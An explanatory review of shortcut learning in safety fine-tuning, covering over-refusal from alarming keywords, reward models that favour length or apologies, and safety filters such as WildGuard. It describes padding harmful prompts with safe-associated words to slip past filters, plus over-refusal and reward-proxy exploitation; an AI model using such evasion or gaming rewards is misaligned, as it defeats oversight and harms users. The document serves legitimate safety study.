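# Shortcut learning as a model of how safety fine-tuning generalizes

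## What shortcut learning is and how it might apply to safety fine-tuning

Shortcut learning happens when a model learns to rely on an easy feature that happened to correlate with the right answer in training, instead of the feature its trainers intended. Researchers developed the idea mainly on image and text classifiers, such as a network that recognises cows by the grass they usually stand on. After pretraining a language model, developers fine-tune it on much smaller datasets to decline dangerous requests and write answers that people prefer. It is an open question whether models also learn shortcuts during fine-tuning, and whether the classifier research predicts which ones.

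Suppose a developer collects a few hundred harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and mixes them with ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. Every harmful request happens to contain an alarming word or phrase like "kill" or "blow up", and no ordinary request does. A model could reproduce every response in this dataset by learning to refuse harmful requests or by learning to refuse requests that contain alarming words. Both rules fit the data equally well, and testing on more requests from the same collection will not show which one the model learned.

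Real datasets are rarely that clean, but models do behave this way. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, on 1,024 general instructions and 256 safety examples. The resulting model refused to explain how to blow up a house, but it also refused to explain how to blow up a balloon and recommended caution when handling balloons. Kim and Kim describe a prompt as the sum of two signals, its intent and its surface wording, and suggest that training on stock refusals teaches the model to refuse based on the wording. They offer this as a way of thinking about the problem and don't claim that the network separates the two signals.

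In this example, the intended feature is the harmfulness of the request, which is the property the trainers want the model to act on. The proxy feature is the alarming word, which correlates with harm in the training data but does not itself make a request harmful.

The standard definition of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which classifies decision rules by the data they work on. An overfitted rule fits the training examples but fails on fresh examples drawn in the same way. A shortcut works on both but fails under distribution shift, when the data a model is later used on differs from its training data. The intended rule works in all three cases.

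Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example in which a small network learns to sort pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned location. Sorting by shape would also have worked in training, as would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller, so the pictures alone could not determine which rule the trainers intended. Geirhos and colleagues note in a footnote that a convolutional network, whose design makes location hard to use, would not have taken this shortcut. Which of several equally well-fitting rules gets learned therefore depends on the learner as well as the data.

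### The two-by-two grid

A request can be harmful or harmless, and it can contain the alarming word or not, which makes four kinds of request. The imagined refusal dataset contains only two of them, harmful requests with the word and harmless requests without it. It determines the right behaviour for those two kinds but not for the other two, so exactly four rules fit the data perfectly.

| Request | In training? | "Refuse harm" | "Refuse the word" | "Refuse if either" | "Refuse only if both" |
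|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I blow up a house? (harm, word) | yes | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| How do I bake bread? (no harm, no word) | yes | answers | answers | answers | answers |
| How do I blow up a balloon? (no harm, word) | no | answers | refuses | refuses | answers |
| How do I read my neighbour's email without her noticing? (harm, no word) | no | refuses | answers | refuses | answers |

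Only the off-diagonal requests, about the balloon and the email, can distinguish these rules, and both are needed. A model that refuses the balloon question may have learned only the word, or it may refuse on either signal and handle the email question correctly. These two models differ greatly in safety. Much of the evidence on refusal covers only the balloon cell, so it is easy to read too much into it.

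The LessWrong post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* applies the same grid to pairs of 37 text features. In its running example, the training data contain Spanish code and English prose, and the test data contain Spanish prose and English code.

### How developers train refusals and preferences

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers then adjust the model's weights to make the desired responses to example prompts more probable. To teach refusal, they include harmful requests paired with responses that decline to help. Over-refusal is declining harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones on the surface, as in the balloon answer.

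Other methods start from a preference pair, which is two responses to one prompt with a label for the better one. The label comes from a human rater or from another model. Developers can use a large set of pairs to train a reward model, which gives each response a score *r*. In the usual formulation the reward model's probability that response A beats response B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

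and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the labels as well as possible. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Any property that regularly separates the preferred response from the rejected one can therefore carry the score, whether or not the raters cared about it.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline.

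The same grid applies to preference data. Suppose the better response in each pair is nearly always the longer one. Quality is then the intended feature, length is the proxy, and the off-diagonal cases are the pairs in which the shorter response is better. In RLHF, the reward model can learn to score responses by length, and the language model can learn a shortcut of its own even if the reward model scores correctly.

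### Three conditions for a shortcut

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an agent keeps its skills under distribution shift but uses them to pursue a goal its trainers did not intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end.

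Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, widened the definition to cover any learning system, including language models. They concede that the concept does not predict in advance whether training will produce the intended goal or the other one. It establishes only that both can happen. The shortcut account is more ambitious, because it names the circumstances in which the proxy should win:

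1. The proxy predicts the label in the training data.
2. The model can extract and use the proxy more easily than the intended feature.
3. Counterexamples, meaning training examples in which the proxy and the intended feature point to different answers, are rare or absent.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls the first two predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the training label, and availability is how easily the model can extract and use the feature. In the paper's synthetic classification tasks, a model could rely more on a sufficiently available feature even when another feature predicted the label better.

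The coin game is a reason to list counterexamples separately from the proxy's predictivity, even though each one lowers that predictivity a little. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, although "run to the right" still fitted at least 98% of the levels.

The most direct test of the conditions in a language model trained by reinforcement learning is a small study by Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They gave GPT-2, a small model that was already old by then, the openings of film reviews and rewarded it for continuing in a positive tone if a target feature was present and in a negative tone if it was absent. In one task the target was a rating above 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt, and the proxy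 was the word "review" after the rating. A separate sentiment model scored the tone, and the reward was always based on the target, so it never favoured the proxy.

They measured a feature's availability before fine-tuning as the number of bits a simple classifier needs to encode whether the feature is present, given GPT-2's representation of the text. Fewer bits mean the feature is easier. When the training data contained no counterexamples, the easier the target was relative to the proxy, the better the model did on the off-diagonal prompts, as the second condition predicts.

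The share of counterexamples needed also depended on this ratio. To behave well on prompts that had the proxy but not the target, the model needed no counterexamples with the easiest targets, 1% in one task, 5% in the rating task and 50% in a task that required counting spaces. "Rare" in the third condition therefore has no fixed threshold, since 5% can be more than enough or far too little depending on how hard the intended feature is to pick out.

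All the counterexamples in this experiment had the proxy without the target, like the balloon question. The target without the proxy, as in the email question, never appeared in training. Adding more counterexamples improved behaviour on these unseen cases in the rating task, but not reliably in most of the other tasks. As the table shows, adding balloon questions to the refusal dataset rules out "refuse the word" and "refuse if either", but not "refuse only if both". So a developer who fixes over-refusal by training on harmless questions with alarming words may not have made the model any better at refusing harmful requests that sound innocent.

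This supports only limited conclusions. Cruz and colleagues tested one proxy at a time and discarded runs in which the model did badly on prompts with neither feature. Their targets, such as ratings and spacing, were also artificial.

The second condition is the most vulnerable part of the account when it is applied to safety training. The star-and-moon network had learned nothing about shape before training, but a language model has already been pretrained on text full of crimes, warnings, moral arguments and people refusing to do things. Harm may therefore already be an easy feature for it. If so, the model could generalise as intended even from a badly confounded dataset. The account would predict that too, provided somebody had measured availability beforehand. Without such a measurement, the account can explain either outcome after the fact, which makes it much less useful.

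### When the labels themselves reward the proxy

A model can also follow a proxy because its trainers rewarded the proxy. If raters prefer longer answers even when they are worse, a reward model that favors length has learned its labels correctly. Shah and colleagues distinguish wrong feedback from feedback that is correct but underspecified, and they count only failures from the second kind as goal misgeneralization.

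Shah and colleagues' own example is hard to classify. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculate that its training included few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" fitted the data as well as the intended rule did. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, and they may have preferred the harmful answer. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that raters had split on such questions. Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided.

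Checking how raters labelled the off-diagonal pairs, in which the better response is the shorter one, would show which explanation is right. If raters chose the better response and such pairs were just scarce, adding more of them should help. If raters chose the longer response anyway, more data from the same raters will strengthen the proxy. The model's behaviour alone can't distinguish these explanations because it looks the same under both.

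### Encoding harm without acting on it

Safety fine-tuning does not guarantee that a model that can recognise harm will use that ability when it decides whether to refuse. Fine-tuning adjusts a model according to its outputs. If an alarming word appears in the training requests exactly when they are harmful, refusing because of the word produces the same outputs as refusing because of the harm. A model that already refuses because of the word therefore has little pressure to use its representation of harm in the decision, and no pressure to lose that representation.

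Image classifiers offer a clear example of shortcut learning. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained a network to tell landbirds from waterbirds on photographs in which most landbirds appeared on land and most waterbirds over water. Its accuracy was 68.8% on the combination of bird and background it classified worst. Retraining only the last layer, on a balanced set of photographs in which background was not correlated with bird type, raised that figure to 91.1%. The earlier layers had already encoded the birds well enough, but the last layer had given the background too much weight. Like a language model at the start of safety training, the network had been pretrained on a large general dataset. The parallel is loose, though, because a language model has no single final layer that determines whether it refuses.

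Shah and colleagues give a hypothetical version in which an assistant learns to schedule a woman's social life before the pandemic, when she always met friends in restaurants. It keeps booking restaurants during the pandemic, even though it has the information that she now prefers video calls. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) argues that language models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. If that is right, finding a representation of harm in a model's activations does not show which rule the model uses to refuse. Finding that out requires asking the model about the balloon and the email.

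## Shortcuts in image classifiers, text classifiers and harmful-content filters

Since about 2019, researchers have tested classifiers with their own versions of the balloon and email questions. They build a test set of cases in which the proxy and the intended feature disagree, then measure how far accuracy falls. Two of these test sets, one of bird pictures and one of sentence pairs, became standard. The models that failed on them are small and old by current standards, but most of the theory about which feature a model relies on developed around results like these. The filters that developers use to screen prompts are also classifiers, and they fail in some of the same ways.

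### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* so that they could control the proxy exactly. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. All four combinations occur, but only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on each background.

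They then fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on a large collection of photographs. Its average accuracy was 97.3% on test pictures with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training set, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. On the training pictures it scored 100% in every combination. The network had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that covered new ones. A large enough network can easily do this by fitting odd cases one by one, so counterexamples only correct a shortcut if the model has to change its rule to fit them.

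When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, accuracy was 6.7% on the worst combination and 93.8% on average. The network seems to have been classifying images mainly by background at that stage, and it learned the exceptions later.

Their remedy, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), minimises the error of whichever group is currently doing worst. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, so 56 pictures have little effect. By itself, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9% on Waterbirds but did not improve it on a second dataset, of celebrity faces, in which hair colour was the intended feature and gender the proxy. This is because a network that has fitted every training example has almost no error left in any group for group DRO to reduce. When Sagawa and colleagues also stopped training early, or put a strong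 penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy rose to between 84% and 89% on both datasets, and average accuracy fell by a few points at most.

Group DRO also requires someone to know the proxy and label it in the training data. To test how exact that knowledge must be, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label in the face dataset with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the true label and 37.8% with ordinary training under the same weight penalty. A rough guess at the proxy gave most of the improvement that the true label gave, which is encouraging for anyone who has to guess what a refusal dataset is confounded with.

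### Word overlap in HANS

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" implies the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it uses the same words. A model that predicts "implied" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words will get the first pair right and the second wrong.

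In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models predict that a premise implies a hypothesis whenever all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. Their suspicion came from MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 premise-hypothesis pairs. Among the pairs with this overlap, the premise implies the hypothesis in 2,158 and does not in only 261. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model can classify them correctly by learning a second shortcut, that a negation only in the premise means contradiction, while keeping the first.

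To test this suspicion, they built the HANS dataset by writing 30 sentence templates and generating 1,000 pairs from each. The overlap rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. The templates cover the general rule and two narrower versions of it, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit of it.

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored 84% on ordinary MNLI test pairs after fine-tuning on MNLI. It scored 95% or more on the HANS pairs where word overlap gives the right answer. On the pairs where overlap gives the wrong answer, it scored 16%, 4% and 16% for the three versions of the overlap rule, though guessing would score 50%. It scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object. Three older architectures mostly did even worse.

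The sentences are somewhat hard for people. Online workers got 76% right, but they did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so difficulty alone cannot explain errors that fall almost entirely in one half.

### Why the easier feature wins

In Waterbirds, the background predicts the label 95% of the time, while the bird always predicts it. A learner that picked the most predictive feature would pick the bird, so something other than predictiveness must lead models to use the background.

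In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020; not the Shah who co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*) argue that networks favour simple features. For example, in telling white swans from bears, a very simple rule based on colour fails only on polar bears, while a rule based on shape is almost perfectly accurate but complicated. They define a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible using that feature. A feature that separates the classes at one threshold needs one piece, and a feature on which the two classes alternate in five bands needs four.

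They then built data in which each example is a list of 50 numbers. The first number separates the classes at a single threshold, and each of the other 49 has the five alternating bands. Any one of the 50 predicts the label perfectly. To see which numbers the trained networks used, they shuffled some of them among examples and left the rest unchanged. Shuffling the first number reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the other 49 left it essentially unchanged. The networks also relied on the simpler feature in images that put a handwritten digit above a photograph, zero with a car and one with a truck. They used the digit and ignored the vehicle.

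Another dataset had noise in the first number in 10% of the examples, so a classifier using only that number could reach at most 95% accuracy, while one using the other numbers could still reach 100%. The networks relied on the first number anyway, so the bias lowered their accuracy even on data like their training data. Neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs fixed this.

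This evidence is strong for constructed data and weaker for anything else. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, attributes the reliance on half-artificial datasets to the lack of a general definition of a feature. Nobody can measure the simplicity of a feature such as "this request would hurt someone" by counting its straight pieces.

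Simplicity bias names a preference without saying how training produces it. Gradient starvation is a proposed mechanism. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which applies it to features that are frequent in the training data and slow down the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed the idea for cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of error in classification. With two classes, the loss on one example is

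log(1 + e^(−m))

where m is the margin, the network's score for the correct class against the wrong one. Training changes the weights in proportion to the slope of this loss, whose size is 1 / (1 + e^m). At m = 0, when the network has no idea, the slope is 0.5. At m = 5 it is about 0.0067, some 75 times smaller.

If the network learns the background first, its margin on every ordinary picture grows, the slope of the loss on those pictures shrinks towards zero, and they stop contributing to learning. Those pictures contain nearly all the evidence about what waterbirds look like, so little signal remains for learning the bird's shape, even though the shape is still in the data.

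Pezeshki and colleagues show shortcut learning in a task with two input features. When the two classes slightly overlapped along the horizontal axis, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both features. When they shifted the points just enough to leave a thin gap between the classes, the network learned a boundary that used only the horizontal feature and ran very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a change of optimiser made no difference.

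They also prove a version of the claim. They break the training data into independent directions and assign each a strength, which is different from the feature strength discussed later for text features. If two directions are coupled and the first is stronger, strengthening the first further reduces the network's final response to the second. The proof assumes a very wide, randomly initialised network, which behaves almost like a linear function of its weights. Based on this analysis, they propose a remedy called spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs instead of large weights. This limits the network's confidence on the first feature, so examples with that feature keep contributing to training.

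Starvation need not do harm. If the dominant feature also holds in later use, ignoring the weaker ones can protect against overfitting.

The same arithmetic applies to reward models, because the usual way of training them minimises exactly this loss, with the difference between the two responses' scores as the margin. Once a reward model can separate most pairs by length, it learns little more about quality from those pairs. The theorem is harder to apply here, since a reward model usually starts from a pretrained language model rather than random weights.

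Shah and colleagues describe networks that rely only on the simplest feature, whereas Hermann and colleagues vary a feature's predictivity and availability separately and study how networks trade one against the other. Their theory attributes the bias toward available features to nonlinearity, since the bias appears in a network with one hidden layer of standard nonlinear units but not in a purely linear model. On natural images, they found that vision networks in practical use rely on non-core features more than the statistics of the data justify.

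*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rises with its correlation with the label, so the two cannot be cleanly separated when both come from the same training data. On Waterbirds, the measure also missed one of two shortcuts, the one the network learned later. Cruz and colleagues avoided the first problem in their film-review study by measuring how easily GPT-2 could pick out each feature before any fine-tuning.

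### What pretraining changes

These theories describe what a network learns from its training data, but a pretrained network has already learned a good deal before fine-tuning. Earlier tests had shown that BERT handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on MNLI, it still scored 0% on the HANS examples that swap the two. They concluded that BERT probably had the information it needed, but had not learned from MNLI how to use it to judge whether one sentence implies another.

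If that is right, a developer may only need to re-weight what the network already encodes. Izmailov and colleagues' success with retraining only the last layer on Waterbirds fits this well. Results on text are mixed. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) applied the method, which they credit to Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, to two tasks. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments that people have labelled toxic or not, retraining BERT's last layer on balanced groups raised accuracy on the worst combination of label and demographic group from 59.0% to 71.8%. On natural language inference, it lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary test pairs by 3.4 points and made the model no more robust. They argue that a retrained last layer cannot re-weight grammatical patterns that are spread over three possible labels. So BERT may encode the subject and object somewhere, but not in the summary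 that its last layer uses.

Better pretraining can also reduce reliance on shortcuts without any specific remedy. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, scored about 74% on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI, against about 52% for BERT in the same study. On CivilComments, however, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 3.3 points below BERT's. More pretraining made grammar easier to use but did not separate a comment's subject, such as Muslims or gay people, from whether the comment was toxic. These results give some reason to doubt that larger models will stop using shortcuts on their own, though both models are small by current standards.

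The other remedy is to add counterexamples to the training data. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the MNLI training set, an increase of about 8%. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its accuracy on ordinary pairs did not change. Since BERT might merely have learned the templates, they repeated the experiment with some templates held out. Its accuracy on pairs with swapped subjects and objects, which were now missing from the added data, rose from 0% to 100%. On a separate dataset of comparative sentences, its accuracy on pairs where word overlap misleads rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

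BERT's accuracy fell on some held-out templates. Before the additions, it was always right that "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies "The tourists supported the authors". When the additions included passive premises that didn't imply the hypothesis but none like this one that did, it scored 0% on this template. It had apparently learned that passive premises imply nothing, replacing the old shortcut with a new one. Adding harmless questions with alarming words to a refusal dataset could likewise teach a model a new shortcut if those questions share some other feature.

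McCoy and colleagues left open how many counterexamples a model needs to avoid learning a shortcut. There is no fixed threshold across these cases. Counterexamples making up 2% of the data were enough in the coin game, but 5% was not enough in Waterbirds. In MNLI, about 11% of the pairs with complete word overlap contradicted the overlap rule, or under 6% excluding pairs with negation, and BERT still learned the rule.

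Ravuru and Srivastava's main contribution is UNMASK, a pipeline that distinguishes correlations in the data from patterns a model relies on. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns as short pieces of code, such as a test for whether the hypothesis contains "never" or "no". Statistical tests on one part of the data select the patterns associated with a label, which must then be confirmed on a second part. A language model then edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops, the classifier was relying on the pattern. In a human check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the label.

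On MNLI the pipeline kept ten patterns, of which BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither model measurably used the pattern with the strongest association, which pairs "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. That test used only 27 edited pairs, so it could have missed a modest effect. The tests of the other three patterns that RoBERTa didn't rely on used more data. A strong correlation in the training data is a reason to test whether a model relies on it, but isn't enough to show that it does.

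### Keywords in harmful-content filters

A toxicity classifier is a content filter, so the proxies it relies on affect people. When Ravuru and Srivastava edited names of ethnic, racial or religious groups out of comments, BERT's probability for "toxic" fell by about 52 percentage points on average. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so this is an upper limit on the effect of the names alone. The remedies involved a trade-off. One remedy reduces the weight of examples that surface patterns can already classify. When it used UNMASK's patterns instead of a simple list of insulting words, it did better on harmless comments about every demographic group but worse on toxic comments about every group.

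The filters that guard chatbots are larger models. A developer fine-tunes a language model on prompts labelled harmful or safe and runs it alongside the chatbot. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) examined six of these filters, covering WildGuard in the most detail because its training data is public. Much of that data is synthetic, and synthetic data tends to follow patterns.

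They measured how strongly each word w goes with each label y by local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

The logarithm is positive when the label is more common among prompts containing the word than among all prompts. The measure multiplies this logarithm by p(w, y), which is how often the word and the label occur together, so it favours common words. For example, if half of all prompts are harmful, a word with p(w, y) = 0.015 that appears in harmful prompts three times out of four scores about 0.006. A rare word with p(w, y) = 0.0001 that appears only in harmful prompts scores nearly ninety times less.

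The five tokens most associated with "safe" in WildGuard's training data were a question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can", while words such as "write", "create" and "generate" were associated with "harmful". The synthetic safe prompts were mostly questions and the harmful ones mostly commands, so the proxy was the prompt's grammatical form and had little to do with alarming vocabulary.

Tasawong and colleagues tested in two ways whether filters rely on individual words. They first made prompts entirely from words chosen at random from the 100 most associated with harm. These prompts mean nothing, so a filter should pass them. The more such words a prompt contained, the more often WildGuard and Nvidia's NemoGuard rejected it, compared with prompts of random words. They then appended safe-associated words to 683 harmful prompts. With many words added, WildGuard let 20 of the prompts through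 and NemoGuard 135. The filters' detection rates on the same benchmark imply about 5 and 40 without the extra words. The added words thus account for roughly 95 of NemoGuard's misses, about 14% of the harmful prompts, and roughly 15 of WildGuard's, about 2%. Neither test resembles an ordinary prompt, and a filter could reasonably treat a string of a hundred unrelated words as suspicious.

To study the shift in keywords, they ran WildGuard on six benchmarks and calculated the share of words in each that came from the safe-associated and harmful-associated lists. Precision is the share of rejected prompts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the filter rejects.

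| Prompts | Words in safe prompts (safe / harmful list) | Precision | Words in harmful prompts (safe / harmful list) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training set | 33.0% / 16.5% | – | 9.6% / 34.4% | – |
| XSTest | 29.4% / 13.2% | 98.4% | 36.2% / 13.5% | 91.5% |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% / 27.6% | 92.6% | 10.6% / 34.7% | 85.1% |
| OR-Bench | 14.6% / 29.8% | 39.9% | 18.4% / 28.3% | 99.2% |
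| ToxicChat | 10.7% / 23.8% | 57.4% | 8.5% / 30.5% | 91.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3% / 26.3% | 58.2% | 7.4% / 24.7% | 95.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% / 31.2% | 68.8% | 2.5% / 34.3% | 99.0% |

Precision is highest on XSTest, the only benchmark whose safe prompts contain harmful-associated and safe-associated words in the same proportions as the training data. In the other five, safe prompts contain more harmful-associated words than safe-associated ones, and precision is below 70% on four of them. Tasawong and colleagues attribute the lower precision to this shift in keywords.

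The table only partly supports them. Precision also depends on how many harmful prompts a benchmark contains, so the figures are not strictly comparable, and precision on WildGuardTest is still 92.6% despite its shifted words. The harmful prompts in XSTest are stronger evidence against the account. Their words look like those of the safe training prompts, with 36.2% from the safe list and 13.5% from the harmful one. A filter that only counted keywords would have passed most of these prompts, but WildGuard caught 91.5%. Its recall was lowest on WildGuardTest, where the harmful prompts' words closely match training, and Tasawong and colleagues attribute the low recall to prompts written to evade filters. So WildGuard seems to use a good deal of meaning along with the keywords, and the keywords lead to false alarms more than to missed harm.

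They then tried to remove the shortcut from the finished filter. They ran the filter on each prompt with its words shuffled, which keeps the vocabulary but breaks up the sentence. They treated the resulting score as the keywords' contribution and subtracted a share of it from the original score. Correcting at full strength for harmful-associated words raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% and lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for safe-associated words raised recall to 95.0% and lowered precision to 65.1%. The best F1, which balances precision and recall, was 80.8, up from 79.6.

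Subtracting the proxy removes the right decisions it caused along with the wrong ones, and the filter gets no better at telling what a prompt is for. It also removes some useful information, because shuffled words still carry some meaning, so a prompt about poisoning a neighbour stays recognisable in any order. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that reducing the shortcut is insufficient and that training itself has to promote the intended feature, with more varied data and methods aimed at intent. Retraining the last layer on balanced data does something similar by giving the intended feature more weight, but it worked for toxic comments and not for sentence pairs.

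### Apologies and refusal wording

Filters also judge the chatbot's answers, and there they can use refusal wording as a proxy for harmlessness. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that widely used training sets link refusal wording almost exclusively with the label "unharmful" and that filters have learned this association.

A similar correlation exists in preference data. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first two stages of UNMASK, which propose patterns and test them statistically, on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. In its safety subset, the odds of being the preferred answer were 25.5 times as high for responses containing words such as "sorry" and "apologies" as for responses without them, and 89% of the responses with such a word were preferred. The paper's main text gives a higher odds ratio, 161, for apologetic refusals, but its appendix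 gives that number for a narrower pattern, a refusal phrase in answer to a prompt about personal information.

Ravuru and Srivastava had no reward model to test at this point and skipped the editing stage, so the result describes the benchmark and does not show that any model scores responses by their apologies. Their MNLI experiment is a reason for caution, because neither classifier measurably used the pattern with the highest odds ratio.

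It is also unclear how far the apology is a proxy. When Ravuru and Srivastava ran the whole pipeline on film reviews, it found strong correlations between words like "superb" and positive labels, but no reliance on any of those words. They had expected this, because reviewers use such words to express the opinion that the label records. Chatbots likewise usually refuse with "Sorry, I can't help with that", and refusing is the better answer to many harmful requests. The apology becomes a proxy when it accompanies a bad answer, such as a refusal of the balloon question or an apology followed by the harmful instructions anyway. A reward model that scores those responses above better ones without an apology is relying on the wording.

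## Response length in preference data and reward models

Researchers have traced response length much further than they have traced the apologies in RewardBench 2. They have studied it in preference pairs, reward model scores, and the text a language model writes after RLHF.

### From preference pairs to longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, ran the whole RLHF process with Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, once on each of three preference datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of answers to open-ended questions that human raters compared. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from technical forums, with upvotes as the labels. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies, for which a language model wrote the better and worse replies under different prompts.

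| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response wins | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean output before RLHF, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean output after RLHF, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The correlations are calculated across eight answers to the same prompt, so they don't merely reflect that some questions need longer answers. For the last row, Singhal and colleagues sorted outputs into bins 20 tokens wide and counted only the improvement within each bin. Almost no improvement remained on WebGPT. Stack's figure is probably higher because its outputs were already close to the length limit before RLHF.

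They then replaced the reward model with a formula that knows only the length of an answer:

r(y) = 1 − |length(y) / L − 1|

where L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. Language models acting as simulated raters preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets. With the learned reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

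Singhal and colleagues concede that their simulated raters may favour length, but that cannot fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers sampled from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. They suggest that RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages repetition and padding, so the model has to write more descriptively to reach the target length.

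Length does not fit the three conditions for a shortcut very well. It predicts the label only weakly, and the shorter response wins between 37% and 44% of the time, far more often than the overlap rule failed in MNLI. Shortcut learning can still explain the result if quality is very hard for a reward model to detect, as counting spaces was for GPT-2 in the film-review study, where the model needed 50% counterexamples. Singhal and colleagues' training records support this explanation. Their reward models stayed close to undecided on most pairs. When the models were confident, they mostly favored the longer response, and nearly all their confident errors followed the same rule.

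### How RLHF enlarges a small skew

A reward model's scores can correlate highly with response length although the model gives length little weight. If the model has learned little else, even a slight preference for longer answers will produce this correlation. Reinforcement learning can then turn that preference into a large change in outputs.

RLHF maximises the reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The best possible solution makes each answer y more or less likely according to its reward:

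P_new(y) ∝ P_start(y) · e^(r(y) / β)

Suppose a reward model has learned only that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time, as in WebGPT. By the formula that turns scores into preference probabilities, the longer answer then scores ln(0.557 / 0.443) ≈ 0.23 higher. Singhal and colleagues used a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.04. With that value, if the starting model was equally likely to write either answer, the optimal policy writes the longer one about e^(0.23 / 0.04) ≈ 300 times as often. Real training stops far short of this, and real rewards depend on more than length, but a 56-to-44 split in the labels need not produce the same split in the outputs.

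Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, observed this amplification while testing a remedy. They trained reward models on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and averaged the scores of five, each built on a separately pretrained language model. Averaging would cancel many of the models' mistakes if those mistakes differed, and it did help somewhat. When the researchers drew many summaries and kept the highest-scoring one, summaries chosen by an averaged reward beat the starting model's 90% of the time, against 85.3% for those chosen by single reward models.

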